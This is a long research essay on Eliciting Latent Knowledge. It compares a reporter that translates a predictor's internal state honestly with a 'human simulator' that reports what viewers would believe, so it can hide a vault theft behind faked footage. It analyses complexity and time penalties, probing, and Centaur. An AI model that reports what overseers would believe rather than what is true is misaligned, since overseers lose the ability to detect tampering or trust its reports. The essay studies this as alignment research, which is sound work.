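A result in logic leads to a more general form of the worry. An interpretation assigns an object to each name in a language and a set of objects to each property. "The diamond is safe" is true under an interpretation if the object assigned to "the diamond" is in the set assigned to "safe". If we treat the labelled answers as the sentences and the parts of the predictor as the objects, training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes the answers true.

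Such interpretations are easy to find. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is true under some interpretation. So if the predictor has enough parts to serve as objects, such an interpretation exists as long as the labelled answers are consistent with one another. If those answers don't logically imply an answer to a new question, the answer is "yes" under one interpretation that makes them all true and "no" under another. For example, correct labels on nine thefts don't logically imply anything about a tenth.

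The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument around 1980 to challenge the idea that a theory fitting every possible observation can fix what its words refer to. One version reinterprets the words by swapping the diamond with an egg in the kitchen. "The diamond" now refers to the egg, and "is on the pedestal" applies to the egg exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal, to the diamond exactly when the egg is, and to everything else as before. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is then true in exactly the same situations as before, and so is every other sentence if the remaining words are adjusted in the same way.

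This swap is harmless for a reporter because it leaves every answer unchanged, in both labelled and unlabelled scenes. The problem is interpretations that agree with the intended one on the labels but differ elsewhere. A reporter could use the predictor's variable for "viewers will believe the diamond is safe" whenever it sees the words "the diamond is safe". Or it could first work out what the labeller would say, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes this true. Both reporters have a dictionary linking human words to the predictor's variables, so a loose definition would count them as translators, but they answer like the human simulator. Requiring one dictionary to work consistently across many scenes would make the second method harder.

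Another response is to label parts of the predictor instead of the vault. People who study the insides of networks could supply these labels, and a reporter could learn to interpret new parts as they do. The labels would depend on how the predictor works as well as on what it shows. Christiano and colleagues ask how these researchers would decide which interpretation is correct. They write that when a human concept is a very complicated function of a network's activations, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for.

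### What a limit on the translator assumes

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. Putnam answered replies of this kind by arguing that any such constraint is just more theory, whose words can also be reinterpreted. This objection has less force when the constraint is a regularizer used to train a reporter, because a regularizer acts on the network's weights, and reinterpreting a description of it does not change its effect.

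Limiting the map can leave a single answer that is still wrong, as the 64 rules from the beginning show. Suppose the reporter may use at most one of the four features. This leaves ten candidates: each feature, its opposite, "always yes" and "always no". Any two of these agree on at most eight of the 16 combinations, so at most one can fit all ten labels. The one that fits is "answer yes if the footage shows a diamond", which is wrong about every theft hidden by a fake feed. The limit excludes the correct rule because that rule needs two features.

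If the reporter may use two features, only the human simulator's rule and the honest rule fit the labelled examples. The honest rule also checks that the feed is genuine, so a preference for fewer features would select the simulator. If the predictor had a single feature for whether the diamond is in the vault, the honest rule would need only that one, and this preference would no longer favour the simulator.

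## How the translator's description can outgrow the simulator's

The number of features a rule uses is a crude measure of its complexity. Description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the rule, is a more general one. A reporter's program can refer to the predictor's latent state, so it doesn't have to repeat the computation that produced that state.

A complexity penalty adds this cost to the training loss:

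total loss = answer loss + λ × complexity of the reporter

The constant λ sets how heavily complexity counts. If the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every labelled question correctly, their answer losses are equal, and the simpler one has the lower total loss for any positive λ.

Christiano and colleagues' intuitive case for penalizing complexity is that the translator should be simpler than the simulator. To work out what a viewer would conclude, the simulator needs everything the viewer knows about how diamonds, thieves and cameras behave. The translator only needs a way to find the diamond in the latent state. On this account, it has to represent the functions that define each concept, but not how the concepts relate to one another.

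They also consider a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator's description then needs to cover only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. Developers who trusted this narrow reporter could train a general reporter to agree with it.

### A bigger predictor

The counterexample is a very large predictor. Enlarging the predictor doesn't lengthen the simulator's description, which depends on the human model, but it may lengthen the translator's, which consists mainly of the correspondence map c.

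Christiano and colleagues imagine asking a simulator that works in low-level physics how many people are in a room. If its variables describe rigid bodies, the translator has to recognize people among solid shapes. If they describe molecules, the translator may also have to work out which molecules make up each rigid body, and atoms or fields would add further steps. They find it plausible that the translator's description gets more complex with each lower level and eventually becomes longer than the simulator's, even if the translator only answers one kind of question.

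If the map is a chain of steps, its length obeys

length(c) ≤ length(step 1) + length(step 2) + … + a few bits to join them

This is an upper limit, but the argument requires a lower one. A program that counts people from a list of atoms might skip rigid bodies and look for warm lumps of about the right mass. Extra layers make c longer only if no such shortcut exists, which is hard to prove for any map.

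Physics may also be a poor example of the problem. Christiano and colleagues write in a footnote that when the mismatch is a deep one in physics, a suitable regularizer would probably pick out the right translation fairly easily. They give large language models as an example of messier mismatches. Some of the computation inside these models was recognizable in 2021, but much of it was not, and they thought some of it might have no short explanation.

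They also expect messiness to affect when the problem appears. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might work for a real network of up to 10¹², because most of the real network's parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world.

### Christiano's count of the bits

In his June 2021 post on mismatched world models, Christiano compared the two reporters more carefully by counting the length of a description of the whole system, including the AI's world model W′ and the people it has to predict. Part of the description is written out in full, and the rest is filled in afterwards by searching for something that meets a set of conditions.

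| | Honest system | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | W′ with the people left blank, the meaning of language, the map c | W′ with the people left blank, the meaning of language |
| Filled in afterwards | the people | the people and the human world model W |
| Conditions | the people's predicted answers match the honest answers on a small set of correct labels | the people's predicted answers match the simulator's, and W is consistent with W′ |

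Most of the entries appear on both sides and roughly cancel, leaving the length of c on one side and, on the other, the length of W for someone who already knows that W is consistent with W′.

That knowledge can save many bits. Suppose that a model with a description of L bits has a prior probability of 2^(−L). Being told that the right model passes a test rules out all the models that fail it, and then

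bits still needed = −log₂ P(W) + log₂ P(test passed)

With made-up numbers, if W takes 500 bits and the models that pass the test have a combined probability of 2^(−200), specifying W takes only 300 more bits. The map c then has to be shorter than 300 bits for the honest system to win.

The two quantities are closely related, because c and W′ together nearly determine W. Running the AI's model and translating every history with c gives histories in human terms, each with a probability, which is most of what a human world model contains. Writing down c is therefore an indirect way of writing down W. Christiano suspected that describing W directly is shorter. People may have arrived at their world model by looking for simple models that predict well, in which case W would almost automatically have a short description. He saw no reason why a randomly chosen map would tend to produce such a model.

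He also listed ways in which this could be wrong. If c is written down first, the requirement that W agree with the translated version of W′ might save as many bits as it takes to specify c. If c comes last, the requirement that it agree with both models might leave few candidates, though he thought this a bit implausible. The order also matters because the simulator's indirect map c* is built from the human's probabilities and from the rules that say what each model's histories look like on camera. If a reporter had to be specified before any of these were available, c might be the much simpler choice. Christiano did not know how to turn this into an algorithm.

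These doubts are all about whether c can be derived from something else instead of stored in full. Christiano thought it would probably be worth checking the argument against specific examples, and the ARC report contains one such example.

### An example in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

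Christiano and colleagues imagine a world that consists of such a grid. The predictor knows the rules, and its latent state assigns a probability to each history of cells that fits the observations so far. The people in this world can't see cells. They observe only the number of live cells in each square of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the changes in these numbers with seven kinds of object:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
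|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | collisions between objects |
| Stable | varies | stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active emits one on 2% of steps |
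| E | 13 | moves along a row or column, faster than D | Active emits one on 0.1% of steps |

D is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. People in this world notice it when one square's count drops by five and its neighbour's rises by five.

Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D with the function convert_pattern, then adds up the probabilities of the cell histories in the latent state that contain that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator turns each cell history into the counts people would see, runs the function human_inference on those counts, and averages the probabilities people would give.

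The simulator and the translator disagree when something other than a glider produces the same counts. If a large machine on the grid adds and removes live cells at the right times, the simulator reports a D and the translator doesn't.

Christiano and colleagues assume that searching a grid for a pattern and extracting the counts both take short programs, so the remaining comparison is between convert_pattern and human_inference. The only long part of human_inference is the information in the table. If the objects were made of more cells, the table would hardly change, because a larger object only needs a larger number in the second column. But convert_pattern has to contain the patterns, so its length is proportional to the number of cells. For large enough objects, convert_pattern could be longer than human_inference.

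The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the report. A pattern in a box of k by k cells takes at most k² bits, one per cell, so the patterns for A to E take up to 5k² bits. Suppose the human table takes 500 bits.

| Box size k | Five patterns, at most | Human table (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 bits | 500 bits |
| 10 | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| 11 | 605 bits | 500 bits |
| 100 | 50,000 bits | about 570 bits |

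A glider fits in a 3 by 3 box, and for objects of that size the translator is far shorter than the simulator. It becomes longer once k exceeds 10. The last row adds 66 bits to the human table, a generous allowance for five numbers of up to 10,000 at about 13 bits each. A reporter that answers questions only about D needs one pattern, which moves the crossover from k = 11 to k = 23.

### Finding a pattern from a few facts

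The translator could describe the patterns instead of storing them cell by cell. For example, a program could contain the description "the pattern of 13 live cells that travels along a row at this speed" and try patterns until one fits. Its length would then depend on the facts in the description, and hardly at all on k. If several patterns fit, identifying the right one takes only a few more bits, about ten for a choice among a thousand.

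The drawback is that an exhaustive search would never finish in practice, because a k-by-k box has 2^(k²) patterns, or about 10³⁶ when k is 11.

Abram Demski, who has also written about condensation, proposed a measure that combines the two costs. In his terms, an agent has L-knowledge of an answer if it can run a program that gives the right answer in every state and for which

program length + log₂(running time) < L

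Suppose that the facts about each of the five objects take 50 bits and that testing one candidate pattern takes 1,000 steps. The five searches then require 250 bits of description plus log₂(5 × 2^(k²) × 1,000) bits for running time, or about k² + 262 bits in total. If we ignore the simulator's running time, the translator's total now exceeds the simulator's from k = 16 instead of k = 11. Searching helps, but the total still grows with the size of the pattern, because the logarithm turns 2^(k²) tries back into k² bits.

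That holds only if the program has to try every pattern, and the human table suggests a better way. Active regions emit an E on 0.1 percent of steps, so simulating such a region produces one after about 1,000 steps on average. The program can then find the object that has 13 cells and moves in a straight line, and save its pattern. This takes little time and few bits, however large an E is.

A defender of the counterexample could choose objects that have been on the grid since the beginning and that active regions almost never produce. But then a good predictor has to account for them in its starting conditions. If it stores their patterns there, the translator can refer to the stored copies, and picking one out of a million takes 20 bits. The translator has to be long only if the predictor's information about the pattern is spread through its computation in a way that no short description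 can locate. So the example shows that a list of patterns can outgrow the human model, but not that the shortest translator does.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar idea. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, a reporter might contain only the information that diamond is a rare arrangement of quarks that occurs in the earth's mantle and is hard and sparkly, instead of a full definition. It would then search for a function of the predictor's variables that fits this description. A few facts may be enough to identify diamond, and everything else people know about diamonds then becomes a prediction that can confirm the choice. This reporter could be shorter than the simulator, which has to include all those other facts.

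But the simulator also fits the facts. The function "a person would conclude that there is a diamond here" picks out things that, as far as any person can tell, are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the mantle. The search will return this function unless the reporter's description also includes a rule that excludes it.

In the Game of Life, such a rule is simple. It requires every object to be a fixed pattern of cells (or a short cycle of them), which rules out a function that simulates people's beliefs. We can write this rule only because we know what kind of thing an object is in that world. For an arbitrary predictor, Christiano and colleagues propose learning the rule along with the reporter, but they say it isn't clear that a suitable rule exists. They add that machine learning might find one if it exists, but that this gives little reassurance beforehand.

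### Penalties that training can use

So far, complexity has meant the length of the shortest program. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so developers can't train a network on it and use substitutes instead. Christiano and colleagues mention weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail. Their pseudocode uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. They note that this is probably not the most realistic choice and would need care about the network's architecture.

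The sum of squares can differ between two networks that compute the same thing. Suppose a signal passes through two layers that each multiply it by 1. The sum of squares is 2. If the layers multiply by 2 and by ½ instead, the output is unchanged but the sum is 4.25.

The architecture matters even more. A program that looks for a glider everywhere on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid has to store the pattern only once, with an instruction to repeat the check. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, can do much the same with nine weights for the pattern. A network that can't share weights needs a separate copy for each position, or about nine million weights. The simulator has repetitive parts too, so changing the architecture could favour either reporter.

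An ordinary network also runs for a fixed number of steps, so it can't carry out a long search each time someone asks a question. It would have to store the result in its weights, and the penalty would then apply to the full pattern. Christiano and colleagues suggest an architecture that avoids this by letting the reporter do a lot of computation before it sees any particular situation. The reporter could then find the pattern for a diamond once and reuse it for every answer.

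They claim that essentially every penalty of this kind fails if the predictor is large enough. This seems likely for any penalty that roughly follows description length. But for a given architecture and a predictor of realistic size, the argument from description length doesn't establish which reporter gets the lower penalty.

### Whether there is a ceiling

If c could grow without limit, ELK would have a more basic problem than a badly chosen penalty. Demski pointed out that ELK is intractable if the correct translation can be arbitrarily hard to compute, because any training run can only find reporters up to some level of complexity, and the honest reporter could always be more complex than that. He concluded that a solution must include an argument that this case is impossible.

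Christiano replied that the translator can be arbitrarily complex, but probably not relative to the predictor. It might always be a thousandth as complex as the predictor, for example, and so grow without limit as predictors grow. Training both together would then never cost much more than training the predictor alone. He based this hope on the ARC report's idea of knowledge, which covers only what the predictor uses to lower its loss. If so, the reporter may need no more complexity than

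the part of the predictor that does the relevant work + a term that depends only on the human model

This ceiling would answer Demski's worry, but it wouldn't make the complexity penalty reliable. Suppose the simulator takes 10⁹ bits and the translator is a thousandth the size of the predictor. If the predictor takes 10¹¹ bits, the translator takes 10⁸, and the penalty favors the translator. If the predictor takes 10¹³ bits, the translator takes 10¹⁰, and the penalty favors the simulator, even though developers would still easily have the resources for the translator. For the penalty to work at every scale, the translator's length would need a ceiling that doesn't rise with the predictor's size.

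A later post, which extends the arguments of Demski and of Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, objects that Christiano's ceiling covers too little. A predictor may represent where the diamond and the vault's walls are without ever working out whether the diamond is inside the vault, so the reporter has to do that step itself. People could ask endlessly many questions, and there is no limit on how much extra work some of them would take.

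The post does give an upper limit for each single question that has an answer. A person can break the question into smaller ones, and keep breaking those down until each can be answered by looking something up in the predictor. The total length of the steps is then an upper limit on the length of the program that computes the answer. People may even be able to do this by hand, since a clumsy breakdown only makes the limit looser. A reporter that has to answer a fixed, finite list of questions honestly therefore has limited complexity, and the owner of the SmartVault might need only a short list.

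However, the breakdown has to end in facts that the reporter can look up, and an ontology mismatch puts that in doubt. The post assumes that the predictor's readily available information includes at least what people have, or that any gaps take little computation to fill. This would be reasonable if the predictor had a variable for the diamond's position, but if the position is a complicated function of millions of activations, the dispute is over how much computation the lookup takes.

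Gao's argument is about how training selects a reporter. A training method can be thought of as a set of labels plus a preference among the reporters that fit them. A complexity penalty is a preference for short reporters. Gao argued that in the worst case, no preference that doesn't depend on the predictor will reliably select the translator, because which reporter is honest depends on the predictor. For example, two predictors can make identical forecasts even though only one of them represents a theft.

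A commenter on the later post doubted one step of this argument, expecting a translator for one predictor to produce nonsense when attached to another, not to act as a human simulator. That is surely right for most pairs of predictors, and the nonsense would not match the labels. But the argument needs only one pair whose latent states look the same in every scene people can label and use opposite codes for a theft that no viewer could detect. The same short reporter then fits the labels for both predictors but reports the theft correctly for only one.

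Gao also asked how ELK might be solved in practice if it is impossible in general. One hope was that translators stay small because AI systems share many human concepts, which language models especially might learn from text. He had become less optimistic about this. An ideal predictor with unlimited resources would do something like simulating every molecule of air, so at some level of capability the shared concepts must stop being the best ones. It then matters whether systems become dangerous before or after that point. He thought experiments were worthwhile but warned that even if models' concepts became more like human ones as the models grew, the trend could reverse before models were powerful enough to matter.

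### Measuring the size of a translator

Description-length probing is one way to measure this. A probe is a small model trained to read one concept from a network's activations. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a concept that is easy to read from one that takes a lot of effort and data to read.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the latent states for 1,000 scenes, and the sender also has the correct answers to a yes-or-no question about them. The sender wants to transmit the answers in as few bits as possible. Both start with an untrained probe. After each answer, both train their copies on everything sent so far and use the result to predict the next one, and an answer that the probe already expects takes very few bits to send. The total is

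description length = Σ −log₂ P(answer i | state i, probe trained on answers 1 to i − 1)

The sender doesn't need to send the probe, because the receiver trains an identical one. Learning the probe still adds to the length of the message, because the probe predicts the early answers badly and they take more bits to send.

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, sending 1,000 answers without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the latent state has a plain feature for the concept, and the probe learns it from the first 20 answers, which take 20 bits to send. If the remaining 980 take 0.05 bits each, the total is 69 bits. With a more tangled feature, the first 500 answers might take 0.8 bits each and the rest 0.05, for a total of 425 bits. Both probes are equally accurate by the end, but the second translation is about six times as long.

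The result depends on the kind of probe and how it learns, so it measures how hard translation is for one method and is only weak evidence about the length of the shortest possible program. It also depends on which variable the probe has to read. An older example, from 2022 and 2023, is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes, which base their answer on a weighted sum of activations, could easily read whether a tile belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They were poor at reading whether a tile was black or white, while probes with an additional layer did well, which had initially suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

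The two descriptions are closely related. Let m be 1 if the tile belongs to the player about to move, and let t be 1 if that player is black. Otherwise each is 0. Then

tile is black = 1 − m − t + 2mt

The last term multiplies m by t, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product. Once someone had guessed the right variable, translating it to black and white took only one small formula. A mismatch can therefore make translation look much harder than it is. But here people found the right variable themselves, and they could check it because they knew the true position of every tile.

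Some more recent evidence suggests that translation can get easier, since the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues needed became simpler as a language model trained. But their algorithm was for a simple sentence-completion task, and even if a model gets easier to translate as it trains, larger models may not be easier to translate than smaller ones.

Measuring how c grows in something like the SmartVault would require scenes with tampering that fools viewers, labeled by the person who staged it. In scenes that people can follow, the two reporters give the same answers, so a short description found there might belong to either. With the staged scenes, researchers could compare the bits needed to send the true answers with the bits needed to send what viewers believed, and repeat the comparison for larger and larger predictors.

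## What it costs to simulate a human labeller

How long a translator can get before training selects a human simulator instead depends on how complex the simulator is. In the worst-case argument, the simulator is simple, and its complexity does not grow with the size of the predictor. Each of the simulator's three parts takes some bits to describe and some time to run, but a complexity penalty counts only the bits.

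| Part of the simulator | Bits to describe it | Time for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| The human's world model | most of the total | none until inference uses it |
| Inference | few, if one procedure works for every question | from trivial to hopeless |
| Predicted observations | few, because the predictor outputs them | little, for the same reason |

In the Game of Life example, a procedure that takes few bits to describe could take impractically long to run. People in that world infer objects from counts of live cells by going through every possible history of objects, discarding the histories that disagree with the counts, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The procedure can be written in a few lines, but ten objects that could each be in any of 100 squares have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible arrangements at a single moment.

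Reading off the observations also takes computation. Counting the live cells in a 1,000 by 1,000 square means looking at a million cells, while checking one place for a glider means looking at nine. Christiano and colleagues assume that this step takes little computation because people design observations for their own use. A better reason is that the predictor has to compute the counts anyway to make its forecast, so the reporter can reuse them.

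The premise is much more likely to hold for description length in bits than for running time, because the only part of the simulator's description that depends on the predictor is where to find the footage.

### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

The simulator's description may be even shorter. A predictor that forecasts footage with people in it has to predict what they will do, so it probably contains a good model of how people think. A reporter could use that model instead of storing its own, and Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together. As a made-up example, the human's world model might take a billion bits to write out, while specifying where the predictor models people and how to feed that model a video might take only 10,000. The translator would then have to fit into fewer than 10,000 bits to be simpler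 than the simulator.

A reporter that reuses the predictor's model of human reasoning takes fewer bits to specify, but it may not take less time to run. The predictor doesn't need to compute what somebody watching this particular footage would conclude unless the conclusion affects the forecast. If it doesn't, the reporter has to run the model itself. But suppose a guard is watching the same screen and will walk into view if he sees an empty pedestal. The predictor then has to compute what the guard will believe, and a reporter can look that up with very little computation. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a blog post about common misreadings of the problem, mentions the possibility that "what humans think" is easier to translate out of a predictor than the true state of the world.

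Christiano had this kind of reuse in mind when he first wrote about the problem, but the ARC report analyses a simulator that models people on its own. Even if developers found a way to stop a reporter from borrowing a model of people, it could build its own, which might still be simpler than the translator. To rule that out, developers would have to exploit something other than simplicity. Christiano and colleagues expect the two kinds of simulator to behave alike in most other respects, so they treat the one that works alone as the harder problem. Their analysis of it also needs fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain, including those trained on no data about people.

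In practice, they would also train some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor can't infer with certainty what the human evaluators can do.

### How little Centaur had to add

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, give some idea of how much training it takes to simulate people by adapting an existing language model. They took Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with about 70 billion parameters, and left those parameters unchanged. They added small trainable matrices, called adapters, with 0.15 percent as many parameters as the original model, and trained them to predict the choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. This took about five days on one graphics processor. The resulting model, Centaur, reads a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far,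 and predicts their next choice.

The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The first row covers the 10 percent of participants held out from training, and the remaining rows cover experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
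| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that the choice a person actually made was given a probability of 64 percent on average (using the geometric mean), compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized models. Llama without an adapter therefore came close to models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This supports the idea that a network trained on human text already has much of what a simulator needs.

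The adapter has roughly 105 million parameters, or 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, though its information content is surely far lower. It improved the predictions by 0.14 nats per choice, or about 0.2 bits, which adds up to some 2 million bits over all 10.7 million choices. A penalty that counted every stored bit of the adapter would be nearly 800 times as large as that improvement. The penalty would be much smaller if a much smaller adapter predicted almost as well, which would be worth testing.

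Centaur is still very different from a reporter on a superhuman predictor. Its participants chose between slot machines and lotteries, often haphazardly, whereas the SmartVault's labellers judge facts and skip the scenes they are unsure about. Its base model, Llama, learned from human text, but a predictor trained only on a building's cameras might learn little about how people think. Centaur's scores also don't show that an adapter could stay small as the base model grew, which is the most important part of the premise. Nor do they show how large a translator would need to be, for comparison.

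### Fitting the answers without simulating the person

Some critics doubt that Centaur simulates people at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and removed the instructions, leaving only the record of what each participant saw and did. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four. It also beat them when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, which Centaur would have obeyed if it were following instructions. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks. It did best with the original text, so it was making some use of the context.

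Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice or switch. People really do have these tendencies, so using them is legitimate if the goal is prediction. But a model can evidently match many human answers without following the reasoning that led to them.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found another way Centaur differs from people. According to a news report quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to respond within a millisecond. But Binz and colleagues found that it shared at least one human weakness. In a game where participants had to predict either other people or an artificial agent, Centaur predicted people correctly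 64 percent of the time and the agent only 35 percent, similar to the results for human participants in the original study.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. This is a serious complaint in psychology, and it also makes the problem in the worst-case argument harder. Training compares only the answers, so a reporter that gets them right with less computation than human reasoning takes is an even stronger competitor to the translator. A superhuman memory wouldn't make such a reporter honest either, because it could store every frame of the footage and still accept a perfect fake as real.

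*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that although the instruction "predict what a person would say" is short, a reporter that follows it must also reason as people do, which takes longer to specify. The post argues that if the labels contain no mistakes, the reporter will more likely reason its way to the answer directly than add the extra step of predicting a person. It treats the human simulator as one example of a wider class of reporters that work out answers themselves instead of consulting the predictor. These reporters fail on hard questions because they lack the ability to answer them, whatever their goal.

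This partly supports the premise and partly weakens it. If a reporter can't reuse an existing model of people, learning to reason at a human level adds substantial complexity. But the translator has to be simpler than every other reporter in the class, and the simplest of those is at most as complex as the human simulator and may be much simpler. If every training question is about the diamond, a reporter needs a model of diamonds, thieves and cameras, and can leave out nearly everything else that people know.

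### Labellers whose mistakes are known

Researchers can test whether a model has learned to imitate its labeller by using a labeller whose mistakes they know. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels the data for a larger one, and the researchers have the true answers. They need to compare which questions the two models get wrong, because accuracy alone can't reveal imitation. Suppose both models answer 80 out of 100 new yes-or-no questions correctly. If both are wrong about the same 20, the large model has learned to imitate its labeller. If the large model is wrong about four of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, its error rate is 20 percent in both groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's.

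As in the SmartVault, the student can know more than its teacher, but here the training labels contain mistakes, which favour an imitator even without a regularizer. If both models learned from human text, they also share many concepts, so a translator between them could be short. A student may avoid its teacher's mistakes only because they are too irregular to learn. It might readily copy a person's mistakes if they followed a simple pattern, such as believing whatever the camera shows.

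Researchers can also build the pattern in by training "quirky" models, which answer correctly in some contexts and give an erring labeller's answers in others. These models are a good way to test whether a probe can still find the correct answer inside the network when the output is wrong. They are much less informative about how complex a simulation of a human labeller must be, because the researchers choose the error. A rule such as "always round up" takes only a few bits to specify, while a person's mistaken belief about a theft may depend on everything they know about vaults. The correct answers are also already in human terms, so such a model needs no translation from an alien ontology.

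### Labellers with help from AI

The resources needed to simulate a human labeller stay fixed only if the labeller stays the same. In ARC's stronger training plans, AI assistants teach people as much as possible before they label a scene, so a simulator has to imitate people who have had that help. Developers who can build a bigger predictor can also build better assistants, so the assisted labeller's world model may grow with the predictor.

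Suppose the translator is always a thousandth the size of the predictor, an unaided person's model takes 10⁹ bits, and the assisted model grows with the square root of the predictor's size. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Predictor | Translator | Simulator, unaided labeller | Simulator, assisted labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ bits | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹² bits | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁴ bits | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
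| 10¹⁶ bits | 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |

Assistance moves the crossover from a predictor of 10¹² bits to one of 10¹⁴ bits, so a complexity penalty works for larger predictors but still fails once they pass that size. If the assisted model grew in proportion to the predictor and started out larger than the translator, there would be no crossover.

That much growth seems unlikely, for two reasons. There may be a limit to what people can understand through science, however much help they have. And training many separate assistants would be expensive, so developers would probably build them from the predictor's own weights. A simulator could then refer to those weights too, so the assistants' knowledge would add few bits to its description.

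Computation is a more promising obstacle for the simulator, because developers can use far more of it to label a scene than the predictor uses to process one. Suppose the predictor trains on ten billion clips, and the developers are willing to add 10 percent to the training computation to label 10,000 scenes. They can then use 0.1 × 10¹⁰ / 10⁴ = 100,000 times as much computation on each scene as the predictor used on each clip. A reporter that has to answer about as fast as the predictor can't repeat all that work, so it needs a shortcut, and reading the answer from the predictor may be the best one available.

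### Charging for running time

This suggests penalizing or limiting the time the reporter takes to answer. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode times each answer with a clock and includes the elapsed time in the loss. They note that in practice one would instead calculate the time from the architecture, so that gradient descent can reduce it. They also note that the penalty has no effect unless the reporter's weights control how long it runs.

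Intuitively, the translator is faster because it looks the answer up, while the simulator has to do inference throughout the human's net to answer even one simple question. A bigger predictor weakens this advantage. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the reporter does very little with each. If the simulator's running time were constant, a penalty on running time would favour it once the predictor was large enough, just as a complexity penalty does.

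But the simulator's running time isn't constant, because it has to do its inference as well as it can. The translator can reuse the inference that the predictor has already done, and a bigger predictor gives it more to reuse.

In the vault example, the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. Suppose that checking for one weakness in the human's net takes 10⁹ operations, and that the translator takes 10¹¹ operations to find the answer in the predictor's latent state. A simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses takes as long as the translator. If each of the operators' tricks combines two weaknesses, there are 4,950 pairs to check, and the simulator takes about 50 times as long. If each trick combines three, there are 161,700 combinations, and it takes over 1,600 times as long.

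### When the training questions are too easy

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a training set in which the inference isn't that hard. The simulator can be arbitrarily slow on problems that aren't in the training set. If exact inference were possible in the human's net, it would again take a fixed amount of computation, so translation would be slower than simulation for a large enough predictor.

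They grant that exact inference is implausible, because the real world is full of exponentially hard problems. But the hardest ones don't necessarily give the translator an advantage over the simulator. Neither reporter can read an encrypted message that the predictor can't read, so the simulator gains nothing by working on it for a trillion years and may as well give up immediately, as the translator does.

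The Game of Life example can also be extended to computation time. To recognize an object, the translator has to match every cell in its pattern, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that if objects were larger, people's observations would be correspondingly coarser, and human inference would hardly slow down. For large enough objects, the simulator would then be faster than the translator.

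The computation needed to simulate a human labeller depends heavily on how people do inference. If they went through all 10²⁰ arrangements of ten objects, the translator would be faster for any pattern of fewer than about 10²⁰ cells, or up to ten billion cells wide. The translator can also stop at the first cell that doesn't match, which it will usually find quickly. As written, the pseudocode repeats the human inference for every cell history in the latent state, though a sensible simulator would do it once for all the histories that produce the same counts. The counterexample works only if people have quick methods that are good enough for the scenes in the training set. They often do, so the counterexample is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the time penalty fails.

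Christiano and colleagues are much more hopeful about this counterexample than about their earlier ones, because a clever data set might defeat it. The questions would have to be hard to answer by inference in the human's net but easy for someone who knows what really happened. The predictor must have already solved them to make its forecast, and the labeller must know the answers some other way. Translation must also save more time than any other change to the simulator would. They say they have no good method for producing such questions and would rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them.

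One possibility is a long chain of events in which each step depends on the last. Suppose a ball bounces through a thousand pegs out of the camera's sight and then rolls into view. To forecast where it will appear, the predictor has to compute its path past every peg. The labellers check whether the ball touched the red peg using a second camera, whose recording the predictor never receives. The translator can look up the collision in the predictor's computation, but the simulator has to compute the ball's path again.

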